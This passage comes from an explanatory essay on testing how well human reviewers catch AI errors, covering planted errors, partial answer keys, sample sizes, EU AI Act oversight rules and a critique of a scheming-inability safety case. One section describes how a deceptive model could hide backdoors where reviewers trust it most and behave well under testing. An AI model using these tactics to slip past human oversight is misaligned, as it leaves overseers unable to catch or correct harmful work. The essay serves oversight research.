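If an AI's estimates produce a 60% gain in nine cases out of ten and a 108% loss in the tenth, the average is a 43% gain, which would look like a success in a summary report. Morey and colleagues therefore recommend examining separately the cases where the AI does well, struggles and fails.

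The experiment measured concern, not confidence in a verdict, so it is not direct evidence about calibration. Most participants were students, and ten selected cases can't show how often such failures would happen on a ward. The experiment is still good evidence that a hospital could miss a serious problem by looking only at average performance.

Researchers can answer this objection by reporting calibration separately for groups of cases that are known in advance, such as "actions that could cause severe harm". Nobody can identify in advance the cases where the AI is misleading, so researchers need the correction rate for those instead.

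But some failures are too rare to measure by counting errors. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one approval in 1,000 is wrong, an organisation would need about 3,000 approvals in a row without an error. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) write that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the same calculation, showing this would take about three billion error-free approvals. No record of human reviews can support such a claim, so oversight has to be one of several layers of protection.

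### Models that mislead on purpose

Honest mistakes often leave signs that make a reviewer less confident, such as an odd result or a gap in the reasoning. A deceptive model would avoid leaving these signs. It could hide its false claims in the work she finds most convincing, where her approvals have most often been correct.

Suppose a reviewer approved 10,000 changes at 99% confidence, and 9,900 of them were sound. If a later model hid five backdoors in the next 10,000 she approved, her accuracy on those would fall only to 98.95%, even if one backdoor was enough to cause a disaster.

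A reviewer's past calibration also depends on which questions she faced. If she is wrong about 1% of ordinary claims, she could still be wrong about nearly all the claims she gets from a model that has learnt which 1% she gets wrong.

The best reply is to test reviewers against deliberate deception and report the result separately. Researchers can instruct a model to mislead reviewers and count how often the reviewers notice. In one such test by Google DeepMind, which Barrett and colleagues cite, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

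A test of this kind can reveal a weakness but can't rule one out. A model following instructions may deceive less skilfully than one pursuing its own goal, and a model with such a goal might behave well whenever it suspects a test. Barrett and colleagues point out that a sufficiently stealthy model will, by definition, defeat tests designed to detect stealth. Pair calibration should therefore support claims only about honest mistakes. Honest mistakes are still a large part of the problem, because they alone could make automated safety research go badly wrong.

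### Results that expire

A reviewer's calibration can change without any change in her behaviour. In the earlier example, a reviewer who was perfectly calibrated with an 80%-accurate model became 62 points overconfident in her overrides when the model's accuracy rose to 99%. New tasks, new tools and staff turnover can also make an old calibration result misleading.

Safety engineers deal with this by limiting how long a result is considered valid. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers state how long a safety argument is meant to hold and what would invalidate it sooner, such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment. But retesting costs money, and in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) list how often to retest among the difficulties of testing oversight empirically.

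Continuous testing on a small scale takes fewer resources. Suppose an organisation slips ten faulty reports into its reviewers' work every week. If the correction rate fell from 50% to 30%, the difference between the five weeks before the change and the five weeks after would be about twice its standard error. This is fast enough to notice reviewers gradually becoming less careful, but too slow for a new model, which needs a test before people start to rely on it.

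### When nobody has a complete answer key

Measuring calibration requires knowing which answers were right, but experts disagree and answer keys contain mistakes. These mistakes matter most when the model is very accurate. Suppose a model is right on 99% of two-option questions and the answer key is right on 96%, with unrelated errors. They will differ on about 4.9% of the questions, and the key will be wrong in about four out of five of those cases. In those cases, a reviewer who correctly accepted the model's answer would appear to have missed an error. Before calculating a correction rate, researchers should have experts re-examine every item on which the model and the key differ.

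For some tasks, no single expert can supply the answer, but several specialists may each be able to rule something out. A cardiologist may know that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate accuracy from such partial answers.

Their method applies to questions with $K$ options, each belonging to one specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer lies in that person's field. A "yes" gives the right answer, and a "no" rules out one option. If $\hat{q}$ is the share of the "no" cases in which the AI avoided the option that the specialist ruled out, the estimated accuracy is

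$$\hat{A} = (K-1)\,\hat{q} - (K-2)$$

Suppose there are four options and 300 "no" answers, and the AI chose the ruled-out option 20 times. When the AI is wrong, the specialist has a one-in-three chance of ruling out the AI's choice, so 20 such cases suggest about 60 errors, for an estimated accuracy of 80%. The formula gives the same result: 3 × 280/300 − 2 = 0.8.

Partial answers contain less information, so the method needs more of them. To match the precision of $n$ complete answers, it needs

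$$n\left(1 + \frac{K-2}{A}\right)$$

partial ones, where $A$ is the true accuracy. With four options and 80% accuracy, that is 3.5 times as many. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it is 71 times as many.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets. On medical licensing questions, 300 partial answers gave an average accuracy estimate of 92.7% for GPT-5-nano, the same as the full answer key. The estimate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 for 300 complete answers. The method did much worse on a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 possible industries. It estimated the AI's accuracy at 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from complete answers, and the estimate had a standard deviation of 16 points. Combining partial and complete answers gave more stable estimates.

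Yin and colleagues generated the partial answers from answer keys, not from real specialists. Real specialists would sometimes be wrong, and their fields would overlap. The formula also magnifies errors in $\hat{q}$. An error of 1 point shifts the estimated accuracy by 3 points with 4 options and by 15 points with 16.

The method estimates accuracy, but researchers could extend it to calibration by applying it to the pair's final answers at each confidence level. At 80% confidence, about 350 partial answers would give a standard error of 4 points, the same as 100 complete ones. The method would help less with the engineer's ninety-page report, because the formula assumes exactly one right option and a report can have several faults or none.

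### Questions of value

Some questions that overseers face have no answer key because they concern what people value, such as whether a model's reply was respectful or whether a trade-off between privacy and safety was acceptable. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues described people as "definitionally accurate" about human values, which a critic challenged in an online exchange.

The critic argued that people give different answers in different contexts, and sometimes disagree with their own answers on reflection. This would be a paradox if people were always accurate. Bridgers replied that people can misjudge what their values imply, especially under time pressure. She claimed that nothing counts as a human value unless people hold it, so people remain the source of information about values even when that information is hard to obtain. She suggested deliberation, a wider range of participants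 and AI help in spotting inconsistencies.

The critic doubted that better procedures would produce a single answer, since people's conclusions can depend on what they have read or how someone frames an argument. He also argued that if an AI could predict a committee's verdict, it could use the prediction and the committee wouldn't need to meet. Bridgers asked how anyone would know the prediction was accurate without asking people. She accepted that people could be less involved once an AI had proved accurate, but thought some checking would still be needed because values change and systems drift.

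A practical solution for pair calibration is to state exactly what the confidence refers to. "I am 80% sure this reply is acceptable" is hard to score, but it becomes easy to score once a panel has met if it is restated as "I am 80% sure that most of a twelve-person panel would accept this reply after an hour's discussion."

This measures how well the pair predicts the panel, so the critic's objection now applies to the panel. Researchers can test how serious the objection is by giving the same cases to several panels with different framings. If two panels disagree on a fifth of the cases, no reviewer's average agreement with the two can exceed 90%. The organisation then has to choose a procedure and defend it on other grounds, because calibration can't show which panel is right.

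### How many errors a test needs

Even with perfect answer keys, testing the overseers of a very accurate model is expensive. To estimate a correction rate $p$ to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, researchers need about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{0.1^2}$$

model errors. The number is largest when $p$ is 50%, where it comes to 96. How many items the reviewers must check to meet 96 errors depends on how often the model is wrong:

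| Model's error rate | Items needed | Reviewing time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 480 | 80 hours |
| 5% | 1,920 | 320 hours |
| 1% | 9,600 | 1,600 hours |
| 0.1% | 96,000 | 16,000 hours |

Narrowing the margin to five points would quadruple each figure. The calculation also treats every error as independent. If a few reviewers check all the items, or many errors are of the same kind, the true uncertainty is larger.

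### Planted errors

The usual remedy is to plant errors, as several of the experiments described earlier did. If researchers insert 96 faults themselves, they don't have to wait for the model to make 96 mistakes, and they know where the faults are.

The main risk is that planted errors are unlike real ones. A person who alters a number in a finished report may leave an inconsistency that a model's own mistake would not. Reviewers could then score well on the test and do badly on real reports. Using real errors from past work avoids this problem, but it biases the test towards errors that somebody could find.

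Researchers can at least check for this difference. They could ask experts to tell planted errors from real ones, and replace the planted errors if the experts do much better than chance. They could also compare correction rates on planted errors with those on the few real errors available. A large gap would mean that planted errors are a poor guide to how well real ones get corrected.

Planting errors also changes how often work is faulty, which distorts calibration. Suppose a reviewer catches half of all faults and never rejects sound work. In a test of 500 reports, 100 of them faulty, she approves 450, and 89% of those are sound. In her normal work, where 1% of reports are faulty, 99.5% of her approvals are sound. If she learnt to state 89% confidence during the test, she would be about 11 points underconfident in her normal work.

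Researchers should therefore measure the correction rate with planted errors and the model's error rate by auditing ordinary work, then combine the two to find how often approvals are right in practice. This assumes that reviewers are as careful in ordinary work as they are when errors have been planted. They may look harder when they keep finding errors, so planted errors should be rare enough not to change how reviewers work.

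### A workable test

These replies suggest a practical test. Suppose a team will review 4,000 AI-written reports over three months. The organisation could add faulty reports to the normal workload and have experts audit a random sample of the rest:

| Part of the test | Reports | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reports, audited by experts | 400 | The model's error rate, the harmful override rate and calibration |
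| Reports with planted honest errors | 100 | The correction rate for mistakes |
| Reports from a model told to mislead | 100 | The correction rate for deliberate deception |

About 5% of the reports would contain a planted fault. The extra reviewing would take about 33 hours at ten minutes a report, compared with 1,600 hours to find enough natural errors at a 1% error rate. The expert audit would probably cost more than the reviewing. The organisation must also remove every faulty report before anyone acts on it.

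For each report, the reviewer would state the probability that it is sound, after finishing her checks and before learning the outcome. The organisation would also record the model's version and confidence, the type of task, how severe an error could be, and who reviewed the report.

The results need three baselines. The first is the model alone, with its own confidence. The second is people without AI, drawn from the same pool and with the same amount of practice, since practice alone improved accuracy in the fact-checking study. The third, which any worthwhile review should beat, is a rule that approves everything and uses the model's past accuracy as its confidence.

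The organisation should report both correction rates, the harmful override rate, the ECE with its direction, and the Brier score, and give separate figures for severe cases. It should set the required levels beforehand. Otherwise, as Langer and colleagues warn, people can later justify almost any form of oversight as the best possible.

The test would still leave a lot of uncertainty. If the audit found four errors in 400 reports, the model's true error rate could be from about 0.3% to 2.5%. With a correction rate of 50%, roughly 0.1% to 1.3% of approvals would be wrong. Each of twelve reviewers would see only about eight planted honest errors, far too few to rank the reviewers. The organisation should repeat the test after any major change to the model, the tools, the tasks or the staff, and otherwise at fixed intervals.

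### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The article sets no minimum correction rate and does not mention calibration.

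It does contain one numerical rule, which requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each person independently catches half of the false matches, the two together catch 75%. If the same faces fool both people, the second adds much less, so the number of people doesn't show how well the check works.

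These requirements do not apply yet because an amending law delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

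Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist that asks, for example, whether the overseer has been told about over-reliance and whether a stop button exists. Or researchers could test whether overseers detect faulty outputs and correctly override them. A checklist takes few resources, but a team that catches no errors could pass it. Testing gives direct evidence, but it needs specialist skills, and the results may not apply in other settings. They suggest combining the two, for example by testing when a checklist gives an unclear result. For oversight that guards against severe harm, a test would be worthwhile even if the checklist finds no problems.

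### What frameworks and safety cases assume

Newer frameworks come closer to requiring results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It describes three increasingly demanding ways for people to do this: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and performing better with it than either would alone. It also distinguishes people who correct single outputs in real time from those who monitor the whole system over weeks. Pair calibration would be most useful to the second group, who could use it to decide which approvals need another check.

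By this standard, calibration is useful only if it helps prevent harm. A reviewer who correctly judges that a system has an 80% chance of being wrong still can't prevent harm if she lacks the authority or time to stop the system. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. In its 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, partly because it lacked the stealth to get past human oversight. Google DeepMind assumed that oversight of AI systems would work at least as well as oversight of human employees. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the case and concluded that the human-oversight baseline was "asserted, not demonstrated".

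They found no description of who would review the AI's work, who could approve it or how quickly anyone could intervene. They also gave examples of ordinary oversight failing when people did the work. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. AI systems could be harder to oversee than employees because they work faster, produce more than people can realistically review, and may repeat one mistake across many copies.

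Barrett and colleagues set out to refute Google DeepMind's argument and had little contact with the company. They could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or published it only as research, but their criticism of the oversight premise applies either way. They found that the published case gave no empirical evidence that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. The case's own test of whether models could sway people's decisions undetected was evidence against relying on human oversight.

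A pair test could supply some of the missing evidence. A developer could report, for example, that reviewers caught 60% of planted errors and 35% of deliberate deceptions, and that the approvals they gave with 95% confidence were right 93% of the time. These figures might well weaken the developer's argument, but they would let outsiders judge how much protection the oversight provides.
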